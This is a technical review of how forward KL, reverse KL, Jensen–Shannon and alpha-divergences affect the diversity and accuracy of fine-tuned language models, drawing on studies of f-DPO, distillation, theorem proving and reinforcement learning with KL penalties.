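The abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference paper makes the same claims as the preprint's. Wang's dissertation, which bases a chapter on the conference paper, reprints all three sets of diversity results unchanged. It adds a recommendation that developers who can train only one model try Jensen–Shannon first, because models trained with it generally give more diverse answers than those trained with reverse KL and because GPT-4 preferred their answers.

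The diversity scores only weakly support the claim that reverse KL gives less varied text. The GPT-4 evidence comes from MT-Bench, where a language model judges answers to 80 open-ended questions with two turns each. Reverse KL won 7.5 per cent of its comparisons with Jensen–Shannon, lost 15.0 per cent and tied 77.5 per cent, which corresponds to 12 wins and 24 losses out of 160. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven roughly 7 per cent of the time. The result is still interesting because reverse KL ranked above Jensen–Shannon on preference accuracy.

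GPT-4 also rated Jensen–Shannon's answers above those of α = 0.5 in 19.0 per cent of comparisons and below them in 7.0 per cent. It rated α = 0.5 above forward KL in 8.8 per cent and below it in 4.4 per cent. The policies with more varied output tended to produce somewhat worse answers in this test, although most comparisons again ended in ties.

### The size of the difference

Temperature changed the distinct scores far more than the choice of divergence did. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.4 increased reverse KL's distinct-1 from 0.0092 to 0.0973, a factor of nearly 11. At any one temperature, forward KL's distinct-1 was between 1.3 and 1.5 times that of reverse KL.

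If scores change smoothly between the tested temperatures, a reverse-KL policy sampled at a temperature of about 1.1 or less would match the distinct scores of forward KL at 1.0. It would need a temperature between 1.2 and 1.3 to match forward KL's self-BLEU. A developer who only wants better diversity scores could raise the temperature instead of changing the divergence. The researchers did not rate the quality of the sampled answers at each temperature, so the experiment does not show which method would give better text.

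The size of forward KL's lead also depends on the score. On distinct-2, the lead was 51 per cent at a temperature of 0.6, 39 per cent at 1.0 and 8 per cent at 1.4. On self-BLEU, it grew from 0.015 at 0.6 to 0.046 at 1.0, then narrowed slightly to 0.041 at 1.4. The choice of divergence therefore seems to matter most at low temperature when diversity is measured by distinct-2, but least there when it is measured by self-BLEU.

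Self-BLEU also behaves oddly for reverse KL as the temperature increases from 0.6 to 1.0. It rises from 0.8667 to 0.880, which would mean that the answers became more alike, yet distinct-1 more than doubles. The same happens with Jensen–Shannon, but not with the other four. The rise accounts for part of the larger self-BLEU gap at 1.0. Differences in answer length or in the number of texts per calculation could explain it, but Wang and colleagues report neither.

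### Pooling, length and repetition

The paper does not explain how the researchers pooled answers to compute distinct-n, but unless the answers were very long, the researchers must have pooled answers to many prompts. If the answers averaged 100 words, 25 answers to one prompt would contain 2,500 words, and a distinct-1 of 0.021 would mean they used only about 53 different words. A single 100-word answer usually contains more than that. Pooling across prompts would mix the variety among answers to the same prompt with the variety between prompts, so the scores would not test mode-seeking directly.

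Length could also explain much of the difference in distinct-n. In ordinary English, the number of different words in a text grows very roughly with the square root of its length, so distinct-1 falls in inverse proportion to that square root. By that rule, if reverse KL's answers were about 1.9 times as long, length alone would explain its lower distinct-1 at 1.0 (0.021 against 0.029). Without the average lengths, nobody can rule this out.

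Repetition within answers is another possible cause, because pooled distinct-n counts it the same way as repetition between answers. A policy that often gets stuck in loops would have a low distinct-n even if it gave very different answers each time. In one sample answer from the paper's appendix, the Jensen–Shannon policy was asked about molecular biology and repeated one sentence about ribosomes until the researchers cut the answer off. In another, the reverse-KL policy was asked for five documentaries and listed *The Act of Killing* five times. Both answers come from MT-Bench, at a temperature of 0.7, so they do not show how common such loops were in the main experiment.

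Entropy might help to separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues give no formula for it and their values are hard to interpret. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the entropy of one next-token prediction cannot exceed log 50,000, or 10.8 nats, yet every entropy in the main table is higher. The limit in bits is 15.6, but an entropy of 12.25 bits per token would mean choosing among nearly 5,000 equally likely tokens at every step, which could not produce readable text. The figures could be totals for whole answers, but a total of 12.25 over 100 tokens is 0.12 per token, which would be surprisingly low at a temperature of 1.0.

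If the figures are totals, length cannot fully explain the results. Longer answers would lower the reverse-KL policy's distinct-n but would tend to raise its entropy, which was the lowest of the six. If the figures are averages, this argument fails.

### Training runs and the missing reference model

Wang and colleagues report one result per divergence, with no repeated runs from different random seeds and no confidence intervals. The ten sets of scores are not independent tests because they all describe the same six policies, so any accident in training one policy would affect all its scores. Some of the margins are also small. On self-BLEU at 0.6, reverse KL and α = 0.3 differ by 0.0056, while the four policies in the more varied group span 0.0096.

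The film reviews provide some of the missing replication. With a different base model and dataset, the entropies follow the same order as on Anthropic HH, from reverse KL through Jensen–Shannon and the three alpha-divergences to forward KL. If the order on each dataset were random, the two would match with a probability of 1 in 720. Even without repeated runs, the entropy differences are therefore unlikely to come from chance alone. The agreement cannot show why they occur, because the same feature of the losses affected both experiments.

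The tables also have no row for the reference model, so they show that the reverse-KL policy was less varied than the forward-KL policy, but not how much variety either lost during fine-tuning. Forward KL might have preserved the range of good answers while the policy learned what people preferred, or the forward-KL policy might have scored as more varied because it had changed less from the reference model.

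## What have other comparisons of divergences found?

Like the f-DPO experiments, two comparisons from earlier in 2023 found that reverse KL gives less varied output. Among later experiments on mathematics, database queries and formal proofs, some favour forward KL or Jensen–Shannon and others favour reverse KL, but they use the divergence for different purposes and measure different things.

### Fitting a target distribution

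Go and colleagues tested f-DPG on 13 tasks, mostly with GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. They used three kinds of target. A filter target keeps only the texts that follow a rule, such as containing the word "amazing", and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A reward target is the tilted distribution that RLHF with a reverse-KL penalty aims for. A distributional target fixes an average property while changing the original model as little as possible. For example, it can require half of the generated biographies to contain more female than male pronouns.

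f-DPG draws texts from the policy and gives each one a pseudo-reward of −f′(π/p), where p is the text's probability under the target. Training then makes texts with above-average pseudo-rewards more likely. The table gives the pseudo-rewards of two texts, relative to a text that has the same probability under the policy and the target. Total variation, the fourth divergence in the study, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions.

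| Divergence | Text with 1/100 of its target probability | Text with 100 times its target probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | +4.6 | −4.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +3.9 | −0.7 |
| Total variation | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL gives a very large reward to a text that the model produces too rarely, and only a very small penalty to one it produces too often. Of the four divergences, only reverse KL has no limit on the penalty for overproduction. That penalty is infinite for a text with zero probability under the target, so Go and colleagues could not use reverse KL with filter targets.

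The researchers' main diversity score was entropy divided by the number of tokens, and they measured alignment by how well the texts showed the desired property. Reverse KL gave high alignment and low diversity, and forward KL gave the opposite. Jensen–Shannon fell between them, and no other divergence beat it on both scores at once in any experiment. When the researchers rewarded positive sentiment, the order stayed the same for larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

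Some results do not fit this pattern. When the task was to include a particular word, reverse KL lowered the entropy, but the generated sentences did not differ significantly in diversity. Forward KL also ended up farther from the target than the other divergences, even when the distance was measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that noise in the pseudo-rewards is the cause. One of their words, "Wikileaks", appears in about eight of every million texts from the original model, so under the filter target a text that contains it starts with a pseudo-reward of about 125,000. A forward-KL policy with high diversity and low alignment may therefore have failed to learn the task. This could also explain the f-DPO results.

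Go and colleagues also tested whether the differences depend on the policy being unable to represent the target. They used a second model with the same architecture as the target, so that the policy could in principle match it exactly. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply at first, but then the policy recovered and covered the rest of the distribution. Forward KL still lagged, with noisy pseudo-rewards. An experimenter who stopped training early could have mistaken the temporary narrowing under reverse KL for permanent mode collapse.

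### Imitating a teacher

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, compared divergences for distilling a T5 teacher with about 3 billion parameters into students with between 77 million and 800 million. In their method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), the student writes a text, and the loss compares the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities at every position.

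They tested forward KL, reverse KL and three versions of a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence,

w · KL(teacher‖m) + (1 − w) · KL(student‖m), with m = w · teacher + (1 − w) · student.

Training behaves as it does under forward KL when the weight w is near 0, and as it does under reverse KL when w is near 1. The researchers used weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

For summaries of news articles, they varied the sampling temperature and plotted quality against self-BLEU. Diversity fell as they moved from forward KL through the Jensen–Shannon versions to reverse KL. The more mode-seeking divergences often gave better summaries, especially at a temperature of 1. Lower temperatures reduced both diversity and the differences in quality between divergences.

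Testing several temperatures helps show whether changing the divergence achieves anything that changing the temperature would not, which the f-DPO experiments left open. If two students have the same self-BLEU but one writes better summaries, its divergence has an advantage that the other student cannot match by changing its temperature. However, the quality score was ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so ROUGE-2 penalizes variety.

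Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best divergence depends on the task. For their main results they chose forward KL for summaries and arithmetic, and Jensen–Shannon with a weight of 0.1 for translation. They evaluated those students with greedy decoding or beam search, which look for a highly probable answer instead of sampling, so variety between samples did not affect the scores.

GKD's forward KL also differs from the textbook version. Forward KL between whole texts is the sum of the token-level forward KLs, averaged over texts the teacher writes, but GKD averages this sum over texts the student writes. If the student stops using one of the teacher's modes, the loss still penalizes this at the token where that mode branches off, but it rarely includes the tokens that would have followed.

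### What pass@k measures

Most later studies train models with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and they use pass@k as evidence of diversity. Calculating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k requires the model's true success rate p on each problem, which is unknown. Researchers therefore sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Kruszewski and colleagues give the standard unbiased estimate,

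pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. For example, if one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs lack it, and the estimate of pass@2 is 0.50. Putting c/n in place of p in the simpler formula gives 0.44, and on average that shortcut underestimates pass@k. The researchers then average the estimates over problems.

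Pass@k rises with accuracy as well as with variety. Suppose a model always solves quadratic equations by completing the square, but makes so many mistakes that only 5 per cent of its answers are right and its pass@10 is 40 per cent. If training reduces the mistakes until 20 per cent of the answers are right, pass@10 rises to 89 per cent, although the model still uses only one method. A model that used four methods with the same overall success rate would have the same pass@10.

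On a single problem, pass@k depends only on the success rate. Variety affects the average over many problems, because a model that tries several approaches is less likely to fail in the same way every time. If pass@1 rises and pass@k falls, the model's successes have become concentrated on fewer problems. A change in pass@k alone is harder to interpret.

Lucky guesses also count towards pass@64. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for language models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a pass@64 of about 6 per cent, or roughly two problems out of 30.

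### Proofs that a computer can check

In α-DPG's experiments, the model has to write a complete proof in Lean, a formal language that a computer can verify, so guessing is not a concern. Kruszewski and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained it on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others, sampling 256 proof attempts per theorem at a temperature of 1. They call pass@1 precision and pass@256 coverage. With 256 samples, pass@256 is the share of theorems that the model proved at least once.

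Most versions of α-DPG were on or near the frontier between precision and coverage, where a model can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. In this method, α = 0 is forward KL and α = 1 is reverse KL. At α = 0.25, α-DPG had the highest coverage of any method in the study and was more precise than the base model. At α = 0.995 and above, it was as precise as models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and usually had better coverage.

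The main reinforcement-learning baseline was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the base model, but the base model overtook it by pass@16. Which model looks better therefore depends on how many attempts the user allows.

Part of the gain in coverage at low α may come from giving more relative weight to theorems the base model rarely proves, rather than from finding different proofs of the same theorem. Suppose a share Z of the base model's proofs of a theorem are correct. The target removes the incorrect proofs and multiplies the probability of each correct one by 1/Z, so the push towards correct proofs at the start of training is proportional to (1/Z)^(1 − α). The lower α is, the faster this push grows as Z falls.

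| Theorem | Push at α = 0.999 | Push at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model succeeds 50% of the time | 1.001 | 1.7 |
| Base model succeeds 1% of the time | 1.005 | 11 (31.6 without the cap on the training signal) |

Near reverse KL, a correct proof counts about the same whether the theorem is easy or hard. At α = 0.25, a correct proof of the harder theorem counts more than six times as much as one of the easier theorem. This extra weight can raise pass@256 even if the model has only one way to prove each theorem.

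The researchers also measured variety directly by calculating the Shannon entropy of the tactics (proof commands) and premises (earlier results) in each model's proofs. Models with more varied proofs generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. This supports the view that low α preserves different ways of proving a theorem, although the extra weight on hard theorems could also explain the correlation.

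A strong reverse-KL penalty had some of the same effects as a low α. GRPO and α-DPG with α at 0.999 made many moderately difficult theorems easy, but the models could no longer prove several harder ones. GRPO with β at 0.1 and α-DPG with α at 0.25 improved on fewer theorems, and only three became unsolvable. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one base model and one task.

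### Rehearsing what the model already knows

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, used the divergence to stop a model from forgetting problems it could already solve. In their method, DPH-RL, the reference model first answers every training prompt eight times. Prompts with enough correct answers form a "near-perfect" set, with a threshold of six for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and seven for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on this set uses only the divergence from the reference model, estimated from stored correct answers, while training on the other prompts uses the reward with no divergence penalty.

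The only part of the forward KL term that depends on the policy is −log π(stored answer), which is the supervised fine-tuning loss. DPH-RL with forward KL therefore combines reinforcement learning on harder prompts with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to easier ones. The reverse KL baseline used KL in its usual role as a penalty during reinforcement learning, so the comparison changed more than the direction of KL.

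The table shows results for Llama after training to write queries in SQL, a database language. Bird is the test set for the training task, and Spider is a different collection of database questions. Greedy accuracy is the share of problems the model solves when it always chooses the most probable token.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
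| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Forward and reverse KL had almost the same pass@16 on Bird, but forward KL was five points ahead on Spider. The gap was wider when the researchers tested the SQL-trained models on six sets of mathematics problems. The average pass@k there was 60.4 per cent before training, 61.0 with forward KL, 60.2 with Jensen–Shannon, 52.4 with GRPO and 48.5 with reverse KL. These results are good evidence that DPH-RL reduces forgetting, but weaker evidence about variety, since a model's pass@k can fall simply because it has become worse at mathematics.

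Li, Zhou and colleagues claim that reverse KL speeds up the loss by narrowing the policy. The mathematics results fit this claim, since reverse KL did worse than no penalty. But on Bird, reverse KL's pass@16 was four points higher than GRPO's, and on Spider the two were equal.

The amount of rehearsal mattered as much as the choice of divergence. Applying Jensen–Shannon to every training prompt instead of only the near-perfect set raised pass@16 from 72.4 to 76.6 per cent on Bird and from 84.1 to 90.3 on Spider, but lowered greedy accuracy on Bird from 62.8 to 57.4. On both datasets, the gain in pass@16 was larger than the difference between forward and reverse KL.

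Li, Zhou and colleagues also trained both models on mathematics. For Llama, forward KL matched or beat reverse KL on all seven test sets, with an average pass@k of 54.4 per cent against 49.6. For Qwen, the averages were 70.4 and 68.0, but the whole difference comes from AIME, where the forward-KL model solved five more problems. Within 64 attempts, it solved 22 of the 30 problems from 2024 and 15 of the 30 from 2025, while the reverse-KL model solved 20 and 12. The small differences on the other five test sets cancel out.

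*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also credits forward KL but does not really test it. Its method, DMPO, samples a group of answers and defines a target distribution that gives more probability to answers with higher rewards. Li, Li and colleagues present DMPO as an approximation to forward KL, but the loss is the average squared difference between this target and the policy's distribution over the group. They argue that squared error resembles KL when the two distributions are close. However, forward and reverse KL also resemble each other then, so the argument doesn't favour either direction.

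DMPO also measures the policy's preferences by average log-probability per token rather than by the probability of the whole answer. If two 100-token answers have average log-probabilities of −0.1 and −0.5 per token, the first is e^40 times as probable, but DMPO treats it as only 1.5 times as probable. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, DMPO scored 43.9 per cent for solution quality and GRPO scored 40.1 per cent. This result is for DMPO as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of forward KL.

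### Results that favour reverse KL

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a penalty for departing from the reference model. Their method, FRPO, includes the penalties on later tokens in each token's training signal, because each token affects the ones that follow. They estimated both KLs from the policy's own samples. One estimator, k3, is never negative, so it always pushes in the same direction. They also tried subtracting the average penalty as a baseline. The table gives pass@16 with k3.

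| Test set | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL with baseline | Reverse KL with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6% | 84.8% | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 22.3% | 32.2% | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 19.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 79.2% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.1% | 58.6% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| MinervaMath | 46.4% | 48.0% | 46.9% | 47.8% |

Without the baseline, reverse KL scored higher than forward KL on five of the six test sets. With it, reverse KL scored higher on four, and forward KL led by seven points on MATH500. Subtracting the baseline when estimating the penalty lowered reverse KL's MATH500 score by 16.6 points, a larger effect than the direction of KL, which made a difference of 9.2 points without the baseline.

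The paper suggests that forward KL did worse because it kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. If this is right, the paper agrees with Go and colleagues that forward KL leaves a policy more varied, and they differ only on whether the variety helps. The MATH500 results give some support to this explanation, since GRPO without any penalty reached 78.6 per cent, three points above forward KL.

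Forward KL failed much more severely in *CRISP* (2026), which trains reasoning models to write shorter solutions. The teacher is the same model as the student, with an added instruction to be concise. The student writes a solution without that instruction, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed between updates, which replace them with the student's current weights, by default every 50 steps.

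In *CRISP*, Qwen3-8B trained with reverse KL kept its original accuracy of 95.7 per cent on MATH-500 while its solutions became 32 per cent shorter. With forward KL, accuracy fell to near zero within about 100 steps, and the answers reached the length limit. According to the paper, reverse KL concentrates updates on text the student generates, whereas forward KL weights them by the teacher's probabilities, which causes instability when the teacher is an outdated copy of the student.

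The changing teacher is an important part of this explanation, because reverse KL also became unstable when the researchers updated the teacher after every step. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 60.8 per cent and its solutions became longer. The collapse of forward KL therefore shows a risk of self-distillation with a changing teacher, and does not directly apply to a fixed reference model. Accuracy and length also don't measure how varied the remaining answers are.

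### Comparing the studies

| Study | Role of the divergence | Source of samples for the divergence | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | Distance to a target | Policy | Entropy per token, alignment | Reverse KL less varied but better aligned |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Distance to a larger teacher | Student | Self-BLEU, ROUGE-2 | Reverse KL less varied, often with better summaries |
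| Kruszewski and colleagues | Distance to the base model's correct answers | Policy | Pass@1, pass@256 | Better coverage near forward KL, better precision near reverse KL |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Penalty, on near-perfect prompts only in DPH-RL | Reference model in DPH-RL | Greedy accuracy, pass@k | Less forgetting with forward KL and Jensen–Shannon |
| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | Penalty | Policy | Pass@16 | Reverse KL better on most test sets |
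| *CRISP* | Distance to a concise copy of the student | Student | Accuracy, length | Forward KL unstable |

The studies agree most closely about variety. Entropy and self-BLEU both indicate less varied output under reverse KL, although Go and colleagues found no matching difference in how much sentences varied from one another in their word-inclusion task. The studies disagree more sharply about whether forward KL makes a model better at solving problems, and several of these disagreements arise because the studies test different things.

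One difference is that forward KL encourages the policy to cover only correct answers in α-DPG and DPH-RL, but all the answers that the reference model tends to give, including its mistakes, in FRPO. Qwen3-1.7B-Base fails to solve about 30 per cent of MATH500 even in 16 attempts, so many of its answers are wrong. Covering a model's correct answers can help with mathematics even if covering all of its answers does not.

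The source of the samples also matters. Suppose the reference model uses a method in 20 per cent of its answers, but the policy now uses it in only 0.1 per cent. About one in five samples from the reference model would still use the method, so a forward-KL loss like DPH-RL's would keep training the policy to use it. If the samples come from the policy, as in FRPO, more than 98 per cent of groups of 16 answers would not contain the method. When the method does appear, forward KL gives it a large weight, but these rare, large weights make training noisy.

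DPH-RL and FRPO favour opposite directions of KL, and differences in purpose do not fully explain why. Both use a divergence from the reference model during reinforcement learning and report pass@k in mathematics. They differ, however, in model size, in the prompts to which the divergence applies and in whether the divergence includes the reference model's mistakes. Applying reverse KL only to DPH-RL's near-perfect prompts would show how much of its advantage comes from the direction of KL rather than from rehearsing correct answers.

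## Are the divergences being compared at equal strength?

The same β can keep a policy close to the reference model under one divergence and barely restrain it under another. A comparison at a single β may therefore show how far each policy moved rather than how each divergence shapes the result. In the f-DPO experiments, for example, the forward-KL policy's accuracy was no better than chance, while the reverse-KL policy reached 67 per cent. The number of levels in the reward partly determines whether a difference in diversity would remain at equal reward.

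### The optimum for one prompt

Let u(y) be the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). For one prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)),

subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β f′(u(y)) has the same value λ for every answer. Rearranging gives

f′(u(y)) = (r(y) − λ)/β.

If f is smooth and strictly convex, f′ takes each value only once, so two answers with the same reward gain or lose probability by the same factor. All six divergences in the f-DPO experiments meet this condition.

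Now suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Let p be the reference model's success rate and s the policy's. Every correct answer then has the ratio s/p and every incorrect one (1 − s)/(1 − p). The success rate fixes the whole policy, and f no longer appears. The divergence and β only determine which success rate the policy reaches:

β = 1 / [f′(s/p) − f′((1 − s)/(1 − p))].

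Take a reference model that gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where the first two are correct.

| Penalty | β | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.50 | 0.605 | 0.363 | 0.033 |
| Forward KL | 0.50 | 0.581 | 0.349 | 0.070 |
| Reverse KL | 0.83 | 0.581 | 0.349 | 0.070 |

At the same β, forward KL looks more varied than reverse KL because it leaves more probability on the incorrect answer. Raising β to 0.83 under reverse KL gives exactly the same policy as forward KL. The probabilities of the two correct answers stay in the ratio 5 to 3 in every row.

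No fixed conversion factor makes β comparable across divergences. The next table gives the β at which each divergence reaches a given success rate from the same reference model, using the f-DPO definitions of the Jensen–Shannon and α divergences.

| Success rate | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | α = 0.5 | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.83 | 1.37 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.052 |
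| 99.9% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.038 | 0.0050 |

Reverse KL's β is 1.7 times forward KL's in the first row and 36 times in the last. An experimenter who tests both divergences at β = 0.1 and 0.01 compares policies with quite different success rates.

The effect of a given β also depends on the reference model's ability. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that reaching a 90 per cent success rate with a reverse-KL penalty requires a β of 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. He recommends specifying the target success rate and deriving β from it.

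### What each penalty resists during training

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same optimum by splitting each KL into three terms. One compares the success rates of the policy and the reference, and the other two compare their distributions over correct answers and over incorrect answers. A pass-or-fail reward depends only on the success rate, so the optimum leaves the proportions within each group unchanged.

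The split also shows how forward and reverse KL can differ before training reaches the optimum. Forward KL multiplies the term for correct answers by the reference model's success rate, and reverse KL multiplies it by the policy's. Suppose the reference solves a hard problem 1 per cent of the time, using two methods equally often. After some training, the policy solves it 90 per cent of the time but uses the second method in only 1 per cent of its correct answers. Among correct answers alone, forward KL is 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64. Once multiplied by the success rates, the shift away from the second method adds 0.016 to the forward-KL penalty and 0.57 to the reverse-KL penalty.

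These amounts are 0.7 and 13 per cent of their respective totals, if the proportions among incorrect answers have not changed. On a problem that the reference model rarely solves, a forward-KL penalty therefore mostly protects the model's many incorrect answers, and can do less than a reverse-KL penalty to protect a correct method.

### One β for many prompts

Training normally uses the same β for every prompt, so matching the average success rate no longer makes the policies identical. For example, the reference model might answer one prompt correctly 80 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time.

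| Penalty | β | Easier prompt | Harder prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.50 | 93.0% | 58.5% | 75.8% |
| Reverse KL | 0.43 | 97.7% | 53.9% | 75.8% |

The forward-KL policy does better on the harder prompt and makes more mistakes on the easier one, so pass@k and diversity scores over all answers could differ between the policies. On each prompt, however, the correct answers keep the same relative proportions as in the reference model. With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum therefore cannot explain why one divergence would give more varied correct answers at the same success rate on each prompt. Any such difference must come from the training process or the limits of the network.

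### Rewards with more than two levels

Reward models give graded scores, and with graded scores the choice of divergence affects the optimum even when the average reward is equal. Suppose the three answers have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, with the same reference probabilities as before. The table pairs a forward-KL optimum with the reverse-KL optimum that has the same average reward.

| Penalty | β | Reward 1 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0 | Average reward | Entropy |
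|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.50 | 74.6% | 18.0% | 7.5% | 0.835 | 0.721 |
| Reverse KL | 0.65 | 73.3% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 0.835 | 0.725 |
| Forward KL | 0.05 | 96.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.976 | 0.184 |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 95.4% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.976 | 0.195 |

Forward KL leaves more probability on the worst answer and less on the middling one than reverse KL does. In the second pair, it leaves more than four times as much on the worst answer. Yet reverse KL has slightly higher entropy in both pairs.

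Dymetman proves that, of all distributions with a given expected reward, the reverse-KL optimum has the smallest reverse KL from the reference model. If the reference gives N answers equal probability, reverse KL equals log N minus the policy's entropy, so the reverse-KL optimum also has the highest entropy of any policy with that expected reward, including those trained with other divergences. If the reference probabilities are unequal, this is no longer guaranteed, and either direction of KL may give the higher entropy.

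This is nearly the opposite of the usual prediction that reverse KL narrows the output. That prediction comes from fitting a fixed target rather than from penalties.

### Tests on tasks with known modes

GX-Chen and colleagues revised their paper for the ICLR 2026 conference. In the abstract of that version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that both KL penalties tend to favour a single high-reward region under common settings, namely a small β and equal rewards for all correct answers. Equal rewards alone do not have this effect, as the three-answer example shows. According to their earlier preprint, the reference probabilities of the correct answers must also differ greatly.

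The preprint tests the theory on artificial problems with 100 possible outputs. In one of them, two groups of outputs have high rewards, of 0.75 and 1.0, but the reference model gives the better group a much lower probability. Under reverse KL, two answers are equally likely at the optimum when

β = (r₂ − r₁) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

With log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, the formula gives 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As this predicts, the trained policy preferred the more familiar answers at a β of 0.15 and the better ones at 0.10. Under the formula, the better answer is about 1.8 times as likely as the more familiar one at 0.10, but about ten billion times as likely at 0.01.

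Forward KL also gave both groups high probability at some values of β but not at others. A comparison at a single β could therefore show one divergence covering both modes and the other covering only one, and a different β could reverse the result.

The researchers then trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write a random number that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. They ran ordinary KL-penalised training with several β values and random seeds, and all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model already favoured before this training.

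GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for their account of the optimum, but it only partly fits. If 80 per cent of the untrained model's valid answers were 1, the same would be true at the optimum. Total collapse to 1 would therefore match the optimum only if the untrained model almost never wrote 2. Any run that settled on 2 would have moved away from the optimum. Chance during training probably contributed, because a run that samples one number more often also reinforces that number more often.

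### Changing the reward instead

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target through the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a good answer z that the reference finds probable. It then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

A good answer gets a larger bonus the less probable it is under the reference. In the example with two correct answers, at a β of 0.5, the second correct answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.26. The reverse-KL optimum then gives each correct answer a probability of 0.487. Under forward KL, the same bonus makes the second answer slightly more probable than the first (0.491 versus 0.445), because the bonus formula comes from the reverse-KL optimum.

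On the task with two numbers, many MARA runs learned to write 1 and 2 almost equally often. The researchers plotted reward against the entropy of valid answers for checkpoints from runs with different β. With both directions of KL, MARA matched ordinary training on correctness and exceeded it on entropy. Such a plot is the right form of comparison because it shows how much entropy each method achieves at each level of reward.

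They also used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests, then tested it on NoveltyBench's prompts. The two versions of MARA reached nearly the same training reward, so this experiment comes close to comparing the KLs at equal strength.

| Model | Training reward | Reward from a second model | EAD | Embedding distance | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
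| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Forward KL scores higher on all three diversity measures and on the second reward model, but the margins are small compared with the uncertainty. On distinct groups, the difference is 0.48, and the standard errors of the two results are 0.23 and 0.26. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.35. A paired comparison by prompt might be more precise.

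*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also changes the reward by dividing it by the probability of the outcome. The KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse, and β only balances matching the rewards against staying near the reference model.

### Collapse under a forward-KL penalty

A forward-KL penalty keeps some probability on every answer the reference model can give, but the amount may be tiny. GX-Chen and colleagues warn on their project page that the optimum under this penalty may not be mass-covering. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) gives a general result about strategies, which are groups of reasoning traces that respond alike to training updates. If the best strategy's lead in reward, divided by β, exceeds some finite threshold, the optimum under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty puts nearly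 all its probability on that strategy.

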